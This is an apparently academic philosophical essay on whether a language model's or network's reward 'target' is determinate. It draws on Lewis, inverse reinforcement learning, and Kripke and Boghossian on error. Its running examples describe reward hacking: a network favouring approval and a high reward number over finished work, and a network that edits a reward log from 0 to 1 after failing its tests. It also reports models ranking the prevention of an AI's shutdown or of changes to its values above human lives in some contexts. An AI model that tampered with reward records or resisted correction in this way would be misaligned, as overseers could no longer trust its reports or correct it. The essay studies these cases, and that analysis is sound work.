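Lewis's work on meaning suggests a way to choose between candidates that fit equally well. Hilary Putnam had argued that any consistent theory comes out true under countless interpretations of its words, as long as the world has enough things in it. Lewis replied in *New Work* (1983) that a good interpretation should not only fit but also assign words to natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. He allowed some trade-off between the two. "Grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterward, is a possible meaning for a word, but a worse one than "blue" if both fit what people say.

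Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how Lewis measured naturalness. Some properties are perfectly natural, and fundamental physics is the best guide to which ones. The naturalness of any other property depends on the length of its shortest definition in terms of those. Williams gives the example of "mass", where physicists' use of the word before the twentieth century fits two quantities equally well, rest mass and a quantity that also includes kinetic energy. Hartry Field concluded that the word had been indeterminate between them. Williams thinks we now take Newton to have been talking about rest mass, which means something other than usage broke the tie.

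Two descriptions of the feature-counting network tie in this way. One is "the number of features". The other is "finished tasks, except that approval and a high number together outweigh a finished task alone". Both fit all four pairs in the table, and Lewis's test would favor whichever has the shorter definition.

The test may favor a simpler target that fits less well, though. Suppose we add a charge for complexity, so that the best candidate is the one that minimizes

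M(c, D) + λ · L(c)

where L(c) is the length of the candidate's definition and λ says how much length matters. Suppose also that "the number of features" costs 0.1 more than "finished tasks". With equal shares for the four pairs in the table, T's mismatch is 0.25, so the number of features wins. With equal shares for all 28 pairs, T is wrong on only one of them and its mismatch falls to about 0.036, so T wins. Naturalness hasn't removed the dependence on D, and we now have to choose λ as well.

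Measuring a theory's simplicity by its length also has problems. Lewis points out that anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a word for it. If "quask" means whichever outcome the network would choose, then "it pursues quasks" is short and fits every policy perfectly. Lewis rules out such words by requiring definitions in perfectly natural terms. But a definition of "approval" or "working software" in the language of physics would be enormously long. A high value in a memory cell might have a shorter definition, which would favor the reward number for reasons unrelated to the network.

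Williams also thinks that Lewis's version has implausible commitments. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* replaces several of Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, with ones that don't need perfectly natural properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a more skeptical view, that we mistake our own concerns and purposes for differences in the world. Lewis was once close to this view. As Williams recounts, Lewis wrote in 1975 that the choice between two grammars for the same language is no more objective than our ways of evaluating grammars. If the same is true of targets, whether a network pursues approval depends partly on what we find simple.

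Some objections to Lewis matter less for a network than for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually know what they mean without working out which meaning is most natural. That is awkward for a theory of what people mean, but a network can have a target without knowing it. The encyclopedia also reports the complaint that Lewis lets the structure of reality decide what a speaker means and leaves the speaker too little to contribute. This complaint does apply to a network, because if two candidate targets fit its behavior equally well and the more natural one is chosen, the deciding fact is about the candidates and not about the network.

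### How far prompts move real models

The choice of D would matter less if language models behaved much the same way across contexts. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence about models' dispositions inconclusive, and they regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires. If a slight rewording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as many means to one goal. They also cite Millière's argument that current training methods create only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. They find some contrary evidence in coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, run tests, and try again when a plan fails. But users supply those agents' goals, and each session starts afresh.

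Recent experiments show that wording alone can have large effects on models' answers. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave several families of models two logically equivalent versions of a choice. The models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one version and 68.8% to the other. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), describing the same odds as gains or as losses changed the advice of all seven models tested. The change was larger than the variation between repeated runs of one prompt, and it was as large on average with conversational paraphrases as with the original templates.

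Some of these differences may arise because the model is sensibly answering different questions. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had a model choose between pairs of names, cities or numbers using many prompts. When one prompt asked which item it would "put first", the model overwhelmingly chose the name or city that came first alphabetically, or the lower number. This shows how the model interpreted the prompt, but little about which items it prefers. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues more generally that if two paraphrases could reasonably mean different things, answering them differently is not evidence of failure.

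*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether models make the same choice when the task around it changes. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task at all. In one part of the study, the models compared countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%.

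In another part of the study, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, gaining money or stopping an AI's shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome and how much of one outcome it would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

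The bare question with no task was one of the more unusual contexts, although earlier studies had used it as a neutral baseline. The models reasoned about it in the same formal, hedging style they used for school essays. A laboratory that tests a model with bare questions has therefore chosen a D, probably one that doesn't resemble deployment.

A model can be very consistent on each input and still vary a great deal between inputs. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice in more than 2,000 everyday dilemmas, 20 times each. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model usually gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. But the values models professed in questionnaires poorly predicted their advice. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive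 option. A D of questionnaires would therefore give a different picture of these models from a D of dilemmas.

Some of a model's attitudes change less with its input than others. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models one-line identities such as "You are a tax accountant." The identities barely changed the models' answers about whether the world is good or safe, but changed many answers about human nature, authority and morality. Long conversations changed both kinds of answer. The answers are professed beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about what a model would choose.

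Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability, one of which is that each session produces a new agent with its own desires. An agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. This reply amounts to limiting D to the inputs that could arise in one session, and accepting it means giving up the claim that the frozen network has a single target.

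The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied outputs. This resembles the case of the feature-counting network, whose choices looked inconsistent until we added the right candidate. The study by Trhlik and colleagues does not rule this out, because it does not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. But "pleasing the user" could explain almost any result after the fact. It is a serious candidate only if someone specifies in advance what would please the user in each context, and the model then does it.

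### When all reasonable weightings agree

The best reply for a dispositionalist is that a network's target is determinate if the same candidate fits best under every reasonable weighting, so we don't need to find the one correct D. If reasonable weightings favor different candidates, there is no fact about which of them is the target. Lewis treats laws of nature similarly. He takes the laws to be the regularities in the true system that best combines simplicity with information or, if several systems tie for best, the regularities that appear in all of them.

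Suppose T and G are the only candidates for the feature-counting network's target. If every reasonable weighting gives the pair of 100 and 011 less than half of the total, T fits better under all of them. If some reasonable weightings give that pair more than half and others less, the choice between T and G is indeterminate. Once we add the number of features as a candidate, it fits better than both T and G under every weighting that gives some share to that pair and some to the other three. The network then has a determinate target, even when the choice between T and G is indeterminate.

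Agreement can also be partial. The models that Trhlik and colleagues tested kept almost the same broad ordering of 50 outcomes in every context, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical orderings). Their exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. In the median case, the amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled between contexts. If those contexts are all reasonable, much of the ordering is determinate, but the exact exchange rates are not. Similarly, a network could determinately prefer approval to finished tasks without there being a determinate number of finished tasks it would give up for one favorable verdict.

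This reply depends on what makes a weighting reasonable. Excluding role-play because it hides the network's real target would be circular. Jared Warren's "normal situations" are one possible standard. Another is that the network must be able to tell from the input which features each outcome has. This second standard excludes inputs of random characters without assuming anything about the target, but it doesn't exclude role-play or an order to reply 011.

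Those inputs can stay in as long as no reasonable weighting consists mostly of them. A network that chooses 100 over 011 except in a few contrived prompts then counts as preferring the finished task under every reasonable weighting. If an ordinary system prompt reverses the choice, reasonable weightings can disagree, because some products use such a prompt and others don't, and a weighting could reflect either. The network then has no single target unless another candidate explains both patterns, though it may have one in each context. The reply also requires one goal to fit best under each weighting, but several goals can fit one policy equally well even when D is fixed.

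## Would complete knowledge of behavior single out one target?

Even if we knew everything a frozen network would do and everyone accepted the same input distribution, several candidate targets might tie for best when scored against the network's policy. Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. They start with a policy and look for the rewards it would be good at earning, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they start with a reward and look for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. "Reward" here means whatever the agent is maximizing, which may differ from the score it received in training. We can therefore write down a candidate target precisely as a reward function, which gives each possible step a number.

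*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that this set can be infinite if we see the agent in only one environment.

### What a perfectly rational agent leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even if the agent never makes a mistake. If it received the same reward whatever happened, every policy would be equally good for it, including the one it follows. Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can rule out this constant reward. Experiments can't reveal the units of reward either. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four different states will behave, in any environment, just like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

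A less obvious ambiguity comes from reward shaping, which adds extra payments to a reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) shows that one kind of extra payment never changes which policy is best:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. R is the original reward, R′ is the shaped reward, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns each state a number.

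Suppose a network moves between two states from the three-feature example, 100 (only the task is done) and 011 (approval and a high number without the task). At each step it chooses its next state. Its original reward is 1 for a step that ends in 100 and 0 for one that ends in 011. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 0 for 100 and 4 for 011.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in 100 | 1 | 1 |
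| Move from 100 to 011 | 0 | 2 |
| Move from 011 to 100 | 1 | −3 |
| Stay in 011 | 0 | −2 |

The best policy is to be in 100 under both the original reward and the shaped one. With the shaped reward, a network that starts in 100 and stays there earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while one that moves to 011 and stays there earns 2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = 0. The original reward gives the same two totals. The shaped reward still looks like an approval-seeker's, because from either state it gives more reward for a step to 011 than for a step to 100.

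The extra rewards cancel out over time. Each step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step subtracts Φ(s′), which discounting shrinks to the same amount. Only −Φ for the starting state remains, and no action can change it.

Behavior in a single environment leaves the target even less determined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best policy reveals which actions are best but not how far the others fall short. A network that always chooses 100 over 011 might lose either almost nothing or a great deal of reward by switching.

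Skalse and colleagues also describe an ambiguity that arises when an action has uncertain results. Suppose that submitting a program leads to 100 half the time and to 011 half the time. If a network gets 1 for 100 and 0 for 011, its expected reward from submitting is 0.5, the same as for a network with those rewards reversed. Their policies can match even though only one of them targets the finished task. If the chance of 100 rises to 90%, the expected reward becomes 0.9 for the first network and 0.1 for the second, so they may now act differently. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward can match the true one in one environment and still have any average value in another for every action whose odds differ between the two.

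An agent that chooses somewhat randomly can reveal more about its reward than one that always chooses the best action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that values some randomness in its choices, so it takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. The probabilities of its actions indicate how much better one action is than another. A constant reward would make this agent choose completely at random, so a strong preference for 100 rules out a constant reward.

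Even complete knowledge of behavior would leave one number per state undetermined. The two-state example has four rewards, one for each action in each state, but the policy gives only two independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Cao and colleagues show that we can choose any value for each state, where a state's value is the total the agent expects from there on. Each set of values gives exactly one reward function that fits the policy.

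### How varied environments help

Amin and Singh show how much an experimenter could learn by designing the environments. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. With the eight outcomes in the three-feature example, three rounds are enough to find the best. If 111 is best and 000 is worst, the experimenter then offers a choice between 100 for certain and a gamble between 111 and 000. Suppose the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of 111. On a scale where 000 is worth 0 and 111 is worth 1, 100 is then worth 0.6. Unless the reward is constant, repeating this for every outcome recovers the whole reward function except for its zero point and scale.

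Cao and colleagues need to observe their partly random agent in only two environments, if its actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Either no single reward fits the agent's behavior in both, or the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Observing the agent under two different discount rates can also determine the reward to this extent. If γ fell to 0.1 in the two-state example, the original reward would still favor 100, but the shaped reward would favor 011, because the later charges would be heavily discounted.

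*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of expert demonstrators is enough to identify the reward when the environment contains certain variables that their actions do not affect. For example, if a network's reward target included the weather but its actions could not change the weather, its choices might never reveal that part of the target.

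These results help a dispositionalist more than an experimenter. For a language model, the environment is part of the input, because a prompt can describe what each action will lead to. The complete policy therefore determines how the model would respond in every environment that a prompt can describe, including those where the odds of 100 and 011 change, whether or not anyone runs the experiments.

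But the theorems assume that the agent pursues the same goal in every environment and is good at achieving it. A prompt that describes a new environment may also change the network's goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that language-model agents meet the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result, such as perfect generalization to new environments.

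### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we don't know how rational the agent is. They are concerned with people, but their mathematics applies to any policy. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy, with all its skills and biases. If p is the planner, R the reward and π the policy, then

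p(R) = π

We know the policy π and have to work out both the planner p and the reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return π for every reward.

Consider a network that chooses the finished task whenever only one option has it. We can read its table of choices in at least three ways. Here is how each reading explains its choice of 100 over 011:

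| Reading | Reward for 100 | Reward for 011 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues finished tasks | 1 | 0 | Choose the higher reward |
| It pursues unfinished tasks and always fails | 0 | 1 | Choose the lower reward |
| It has a habit and no goal | 0 | 0 | Follow the table whatever the rewards are |

If all three use the same rule for breaking ties, they give the same answer for all 28 pairs. Approval also fits if the planner always treats finished tasks as approved. More inputs wouldn't single out one target, because each planner also gives an answer for those.

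Choosing the simplest reading would not single out one target, because several readings are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward. Given any pair that fits the policy, we can recover the policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short instruction builds the habit reading from the policy, so that reading is about as simple as any can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so reading the network as pursuing finished tasks is about as simple as reading it as always failing to pursue unfinished ones.

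Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that for humans the sensible reading is more complex than these odd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. This seems less likely for a network with a very regular table, since "choose the finished task" is short. In that case simplicity would leave a tie rather than favor the wrong answer. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, for the same reason that an invented word like "quask" can make a theory look simple.

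A dispositionalist can reject the second reading. If having a target means being disposed to bring something about, a network that reliably produces finished tasks can't have unfinished tasks as its target. I think this reply works for a complete reversal, but it supports Armstrong and Mindermann's wider point that observation alone doesn't supply the "normative assumptions" we need about what agents are likely to want and how well they pursue it. The expected mismatch M(c, D) already contained one such assumption, that networks choose what they rank higher.

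The difficult cases are partial failures, such as those in an experiment by Arghal and colleagues. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes toward a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the key in 17%. Of its moves that weren't the best available, 75% were toward the key. Perhaps its reward target included a little value for keys as well as for the goal, and it planned well. Or perhaps its target was only the goal, and it planned badly because keys are usually useful in games. Both explanations could produce exactly the same moves.

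### Which ambiguities matter?

The argument doesn't need a unique reward function. Two rewards that differ only in their units have the same target, and Skalse and colleagues similarly call ambiguity unproblematic when every reward that fits leads to the same result. Premise 4, that the network's choices fit exactly one target, depends on whether the rewards that fit those choices differ in how they value things like approval and finished tasks.

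| What behavior leaves open | Does it matter for telling candidates apart? |
|---|---|
| Units and added constants | No |
| Shaping, with the discount fixed | No, because both rewards rank whole courses of action from the same start identically |
| A constant reward | It favors no candidate, but it allows that the network has no target |
| How reward divides among uncertain results | Yes, unless other inputs change the odds |
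| Rewards for features that no action affects | Only if the candidates differ over those features |
| Planner and reward | Yes, and more inputs do not remove the ambiguity |

Shaping can still mislead someone who infers a target from individual rewards. The 2 points for moving to 011 could make the network seem to value approval, but it would have to give up more than it gained. We should therefore compare whole courses of action.

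The problem in the last row is the most serious because, unless we assume something about how the network turns targets into choices, even a complete policy can't tell us whether its target is success or failure. With such an assumption, we can often tell whether the target is approval or finished tasks.

### Could the internals decide?

We might hope to see the planner by looking inside the network. Two systems can behave alike but work differently. In a well-known example from *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone could type, but Block says it has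 "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behavior. A similar case for targets involves two devices that make the same choice between any pair of outcomes. One reads the first digit of each outcome, which shows whether the task is done, and chooses the outcome where it is. The other looks up the answer in a table of only 28 entries, one for each pair. Under the behavioral definition of goal-directedness from AI safety research, the two are equally goal-directed. Someone who defines targets by internal structure can say that only the first device is pursuing finished tasks, because the second never compares outcomes.

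The devices would also respond differently to tampering, and a list of their responses to inputs leaves out this difference. If we change the first device to pick a 0 over a 1 in the first digit, all 16 choices between finished and unfinished tasks reverse. Changing one stored answer in the second device changes one choice.

One objection is that a lookup machine for real conversations could never exist. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that if the behavioral view is a claim about what intelligence is, a merely possible counterexample refutes it. His reply also applies to premise 3, which is a claim about what having a target is. The objection does apply to real networks, though, because none could store a separate answer for each of its possible prompts. A real network must reuse the same computations for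 many prompts, but it could still have memorized its answers to 28 pairs.

Block also recounts Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach's older objection to behavioral accounts of desire, that different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same behavior. This resembles the problem of splitting a policy into a planner and a reward, and it gives us a reason to look for beliefs inside the network.

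Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover their maze-running model's picture of the maze. The probes found a rough map with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's actions broadly agreed with it. Such evidence can help distinguish a bad plan from an unusual goal. If the model turns left because its internal map wrongly puts the goal on the left, the move reflects a mistake about the maze rather than a different goal. But a map that marks the goal square doesn't by itself show that the model is trying to reach it.

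Examining a network's internals helps less in ruling out the complete reversal. One network might give finished tasks a score of 1 and choose the option with the highest score. Another might give unfinished tasks a penalty of 1 and choose the option with the lowest penalty. Their workings differ, but we would naturally say that both pursue finished tasks. We judge this by what the scores and penalties make each network do, so we still have to assume that a target is what a system steers toward.

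Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that both behavioral and internal approaches fail to measure goals objectively. Their main behavioral example is a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. They also ask whether the mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger.

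Complete knowledge of behavior would answer many of these questions. We could see what the mouse does in a maze that has cheese, and whether it follows a replacement piece or ignores cheese after a meal. A network's policy includes what it would do if another grader took over, so knowing the policy would let us tell "this grader's approval" from "any grader's approval". How specific a goal is would stay open only for details that never affect any choice.

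Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to internal approaches are partly experimental. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Neither this classifier nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They infer that goals have no unique signature in the weights, because many different settings can achieve the same goal. They allow that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind. I take that explanation more seriously than they do, because each network's weights determine how well it performs both tasks, and running it on fresh examples would probably reveal which one it had learned in many cases. The experiment shows that weights can be hard to read, but they could still determine the goal.

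Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can depend partly on the agent's surroundings, and this objection is harder to answer. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for cheese while detecting only that it is looking for something yellow. A network might likewise look for the word "pass", which in its training always came from a grader. Its internals might not settle whether its target is the word or the grader's approval. Its behavior on inputs where the word appears without a grader would help, but only if the network can tell that the grader is missing.

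A dispositionalist who accepts Block's argument can still make the wider claim that fixed weights determine both the network's outputs and its internal workings, including how each part would respond if someone altered another. Some of the dispositionalists that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe already count dispositions to form further mental states, so there is a reason to make this claim besides avoiding the counterexample. On this view, the weights would determine whether the network compares outcomes or follows a stored table, even when every output is the same.

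However, the wider claim drops the idea that untested behavior is enough to fix the target. It also requires a reason to treat some internal parts as the target and others as the means of pursuing it, which brings back the privileging problem. And if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that surroundings help determine goals, two networks with identical weights and workings could still have different targets.

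## What separates missing a target from hitting a different one?

Suppose developers freeze a network's weights and run it in a copy of its training software. The software still tests each program the network submits, calculates a reward from the results and copies the reward to a log. The network submits a program that fails the tests, so the calculated reward is 0. The network then changes the log entry from 0 to 1. The calculated reward stays at 0, because the software never reads the log.

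If the network's target was the calculated reward, it failed, perhaps because it wrongly believed that the software reads the log. If its target was the log entry, it succeeded. This is a simple example of the error problem, because the network's actions are the same on both readings.

A goal has to be something the network can fail to reach. According to premise 3, having a target consists in how the network would act. The simplest way to apply this is to equate the target with whatever the network would bring about, but that makes missing impossible. Because the network changed the log, changing the log would count as its target, and if it had deleted the log by accident, deleting the log would have counted as its target instead.

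### Kripke's error and normativity objections

Kripke objected that the dispositional answer to the plus and quus puzzle can't distinguish making a mistake from following a different rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Smith, who never carries when she adds and so gives 28 as the sum of 19 and 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "+", 28 is the right answer.

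Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, finds two faults in the simple dispositional view. Someone who means horse by "horse" is disposed to apply the word to horses, but also to certain cows on a dark night. The view therefore wrongly implies that her word means "horse or cow". It also makes mistakes impossible by definition, since the word correctly applies to anything she is disposed to call "horse".

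We can't identify her mistakes by asking whether other people agree with her. As Boghossian points out, a cow that fools one person on a dark night could fool 17,000 people like her. Comparing the network with others from the same training process has the same weakness. If misleading documentation causes one network to treat the software as reading the log, it will probably have the same effect on the rest.

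Kripke's normativity objection is that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact to settle what someone means. If a woman means addition by "+", she *should* answer 125 when someone asks for 68 + 57, whereas her dispositions concern only what she *would* answer.

This objection has a weak version and a strong one. On the weak version, a meaning must have correctness conditions, so that some uses of a word are correct and others are not. Likewise, a target must have satisfaction conditions, which determine which outcomes would count as success. On the strong version, a meaning must also imply what the speaker ought to do.

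Very few philosophers reject the weak demand, but many reject the strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) names Jerry Fodor, Paul Horwich, Fred Dretske, Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi among them. They argue that we can use "correct" simply to sort uses into true and false. Someone who calls a red object "green" has said something false, but it doesn't follow that she has broken a rule about what she ought to do. Daniel Whiting replies that correctness is itself normative, and that the obligation to speak correctly can be outweighed, for example by a good reason to lie. Hattiangadi answers that the speaker has no such obligation if neither she nor her audience cares about the truth. Boghossian made the classic argument for the strong demand in a 1989 paper, but by 2005 he was one of its critics.

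The strong demand seems out of place for a reward target, because a network can pursue a high number without being obliged to get one. Perhaps a network pursuing the calculated reward ought, in a practical sense, to leave the log alone and pass the tests. But this "ought" follows from the network's target together with facts about the software, so it can't be what gives the network that target.

Rejecting the strong demand does not solve the error problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that problem has little to do with obligations. A dispositionalist still has to explain which of the network's dispositions determine its target and which are dispositions to make mistakes. Boghossian requires a theory of meaning to distinguish the two without using the idea of meaning, and a theory of targets similarly has to distinguish them without assuming what the network is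 aiming at.

### Conditions without mistakes

One proposal is to rule out mistakes by defining the network's target as whatever it would bring about if it knew how the software worked. If a fully informed network would ignore the log and raise the calculated reward, the edit was a failed attempt to raise that reward.

Boghossian argues that nobody can specify conditions that rule out mistakes without mentioning the content of beliefs, which is what a theory of meaning was supposed to explain. In his example, Neil sees a currawong and thinks it is a magpie. He might think so because he believes that magpies look like that, because he believes that no other birds live nearby, or because he trusts everything the Pope says and has heard that the Pope called this bird a magpie. With the right background beliefs, almost anything could lead Neil to think he is seeing a magpie. To guarantee that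 he makes no mistake, we would have to exclude every such set of beliefs, and we can't identify them without saying what they are about.

The network could likewise have edited the log for many reasons. It might have believed that the software reads the log, or that a developer copies the entries into the calculation by hand. Giving it accurate documentation wouldn't rule out all of these beliefs, because the network might think the documentation was out of date.

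This objection is weaker against a theory of targets, as long as something other than the target determines what the network believes. Boghossian's opponents have to explain all content at once. Someone who asks only about the target can take the network's beliefs as given, and may be able to identify some of them with probes, as Arghal and colleagues did for a model in a maze. It is then not circular to ask what the network would do if its beliefs about the software were true. Dispositionalists who, like Stalnaker, define belief and desire in terms of each other cannot give this reply.

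According to Boghossian, Dretske instead chooses the conditions under which someone first acquired a word's meaning. For a network, these are its training episodes, but if the log entry and the calculated reward always matched in training, Dretske's conditions can't show which was the target.

### Stable dispositions in normal situations

Warren starts from normal conditions rather than perfect ones. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, explains Warren's three requirements. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with the person's general thinking. A disposition is general if the person acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of a certain class. It is stable if the share of other responses approaches zero as the person makes more independent attempts. Someone means addition by "+" if she has a general and stable disposition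 to give the sum in normal situations.

These requirements handle occasional slips well. If a network edits the log once in 10,000 episodes and otherwise raises the calculated reward by passing the tests, we can dismiss the edit as an error. But the stability requirement needs to be looser for a network that samples its answers. If a frozen network has a 1% chance of slipping on each independent attempt, its share of slips will approach 1%, not zero, as the number of attempts grows.

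Systematic errors are more of a problem for Warren's requirements. Smith fails to carry even when she is sober, rested and attentive, so her disposition to add without carrying seems to meet all three. A network that edits the log in every episode where it fails the tests would also meet them, because nothing is interfering with its general functioning and it responds the same way almost every time. The edit would therefore count as a success under Warren's requirements, even if the network made it only because of a false belief about the software.

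The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection. If Jones reliably gives the sum in normal situations, she could mean addition and be answering correctly, or she could mean some other function and be answering incorrectly every time. Ruling out the second possibility seems to require describing normal situations as ones in which Jones means addition, which is circular. A dispositionalist about targets can again dismiss the extreme case of a network that always brings about the opposite of its target. But that reply doesn't help with the log, where both readings give the network a target it was plausibly trying to reach.

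Berg argues that the stability requirement also fails to exclude some strange functions. He imagines someone who follows quaddition on prime-numbered attempts (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and addition on the rest. A person who always adds can depart from this pattern only on the prime-numbered attempts, which make up 25% of the first 100 attempts, 16.8% of the first 1,000 and about 7.8% of the first million. The share keeps falling toward zero, so by Warren's test the person who always adds is also stably disposed to follow the strange pattern. Lewis's preference for natural meanings would exclude that pattern, but Warren wanted stability to exclude it.

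Generality has a similar weakness, because it depends on how we sort situations into classes. Berg gives the example of someone who mostly uses "bank" for financial institutions but can also use it correctly for the side of a river, so her rare uses aren't automatically mistakes. A network that edits logs only when unsupervised might be failing at its usual goal, or it might have a second goal for unsupervised work. We can't determine which by counting its edits unless we have already decided whether supervised and unsupervised work belong to one class.

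Warren also has to say what counts as interference. Berg notes that people answer differently without oxygen, yet nobody thinks oxygen interferes with their thinking. Warren answers by referring to the situations in which human cognition evolved and developed. For a network, this would mean its training, so the account no longer relies only on what the network would do now.

### Easy choices

Båve's defense of dispositionalism in *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* starts by dropping the idea that meaning plus requires a disposition to give the sum of any two numbers. Someone who usually gets sums wrong may still have the concept of addition. That depends on how she handles inferences so simple that she could hardly get them wrong, such as concluding that there are m + n things altogether when there are m of one kind and n of another, with no overlap.

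He works out the details for the concept "and". A person has this concept if she would infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", and would also combine the two separate claims into the longer one. She has to make these inferences only when she considers them and has no motivating reason against them. So she can still have the concept if she misses an inference because the sentence is too long for her to take in, or refuses an obvious one because of something she believes, as a logician with an unusual theory might.

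Båve does not explicitly exclude a third kind of exception, in which a neuron fails to fire. If he excluded malfunctions by name, he would have to define them, and the natural definition, "whatever stops the person from making the inference", would be circular. He therefore requires only that the two "would" statements be true of the person sufficiently often over a long enough period.

Developers could offer the network two outcomes that differ only in the log entry and the calculated reward. One would have a log entry of 1 and a calculated reward of 0, and the other would have these values reversed. Choosing between them takes no programming skill or knowledge of what the software reads. If the network usually chooses the outcome with the higher calculated reward, it was probably trying to raise that reward when it edited the log, and it failed because the real task was harder than this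 choice.

Båve's second condition is harder to adapt, because he defines a motivating reason partly in terms of desires. That is acceptable in a theory of what it is to have the concept "and", but it would make a theory of targets circular, since we would need to know what the network wants before we could say whether it had a reason against an option. Keeping the two outcomes alike in other respects removes many competing motives without naming them, but it can't remove all of them. For example, the network might take the second outcome only because it expects an observer to approve of that choice.

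The condition also matters for a network with a permanent restraint in its weights. Båve holds that someone can keep a concept even if a belief always stops her from using it, but not if a neural fault stops her too often. A learned restraint might resemble either the belief or the fault, so his theory doesn't settle whether the network keeps a target that the restraint blocks.

A network's easy choices may also be poor predictors of its harder actions. In their study of everyday dilemmas, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models' stated values poorly predicted the advice they gave. If a network chooses the calculated reward whenever someone asks, but edits the log whenever it can, its choice when asked might show only how it answers questions. Båve discusses concepts, not goals, and leaves the normativity objection aside.

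### What happens after a failure?

Philosophers who study goal-directed machines have faced the same difficulty since the 1940s. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls it the problem of failure. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener, Ernest Nagel and others wanted to explain goals without referring to minds, so that one theory could cover falcons and heat-seeking missiles. They relied on two features of behavior:

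- A system is plastic toward an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
- It is persistent toward an outcome if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, so as to stay on course.

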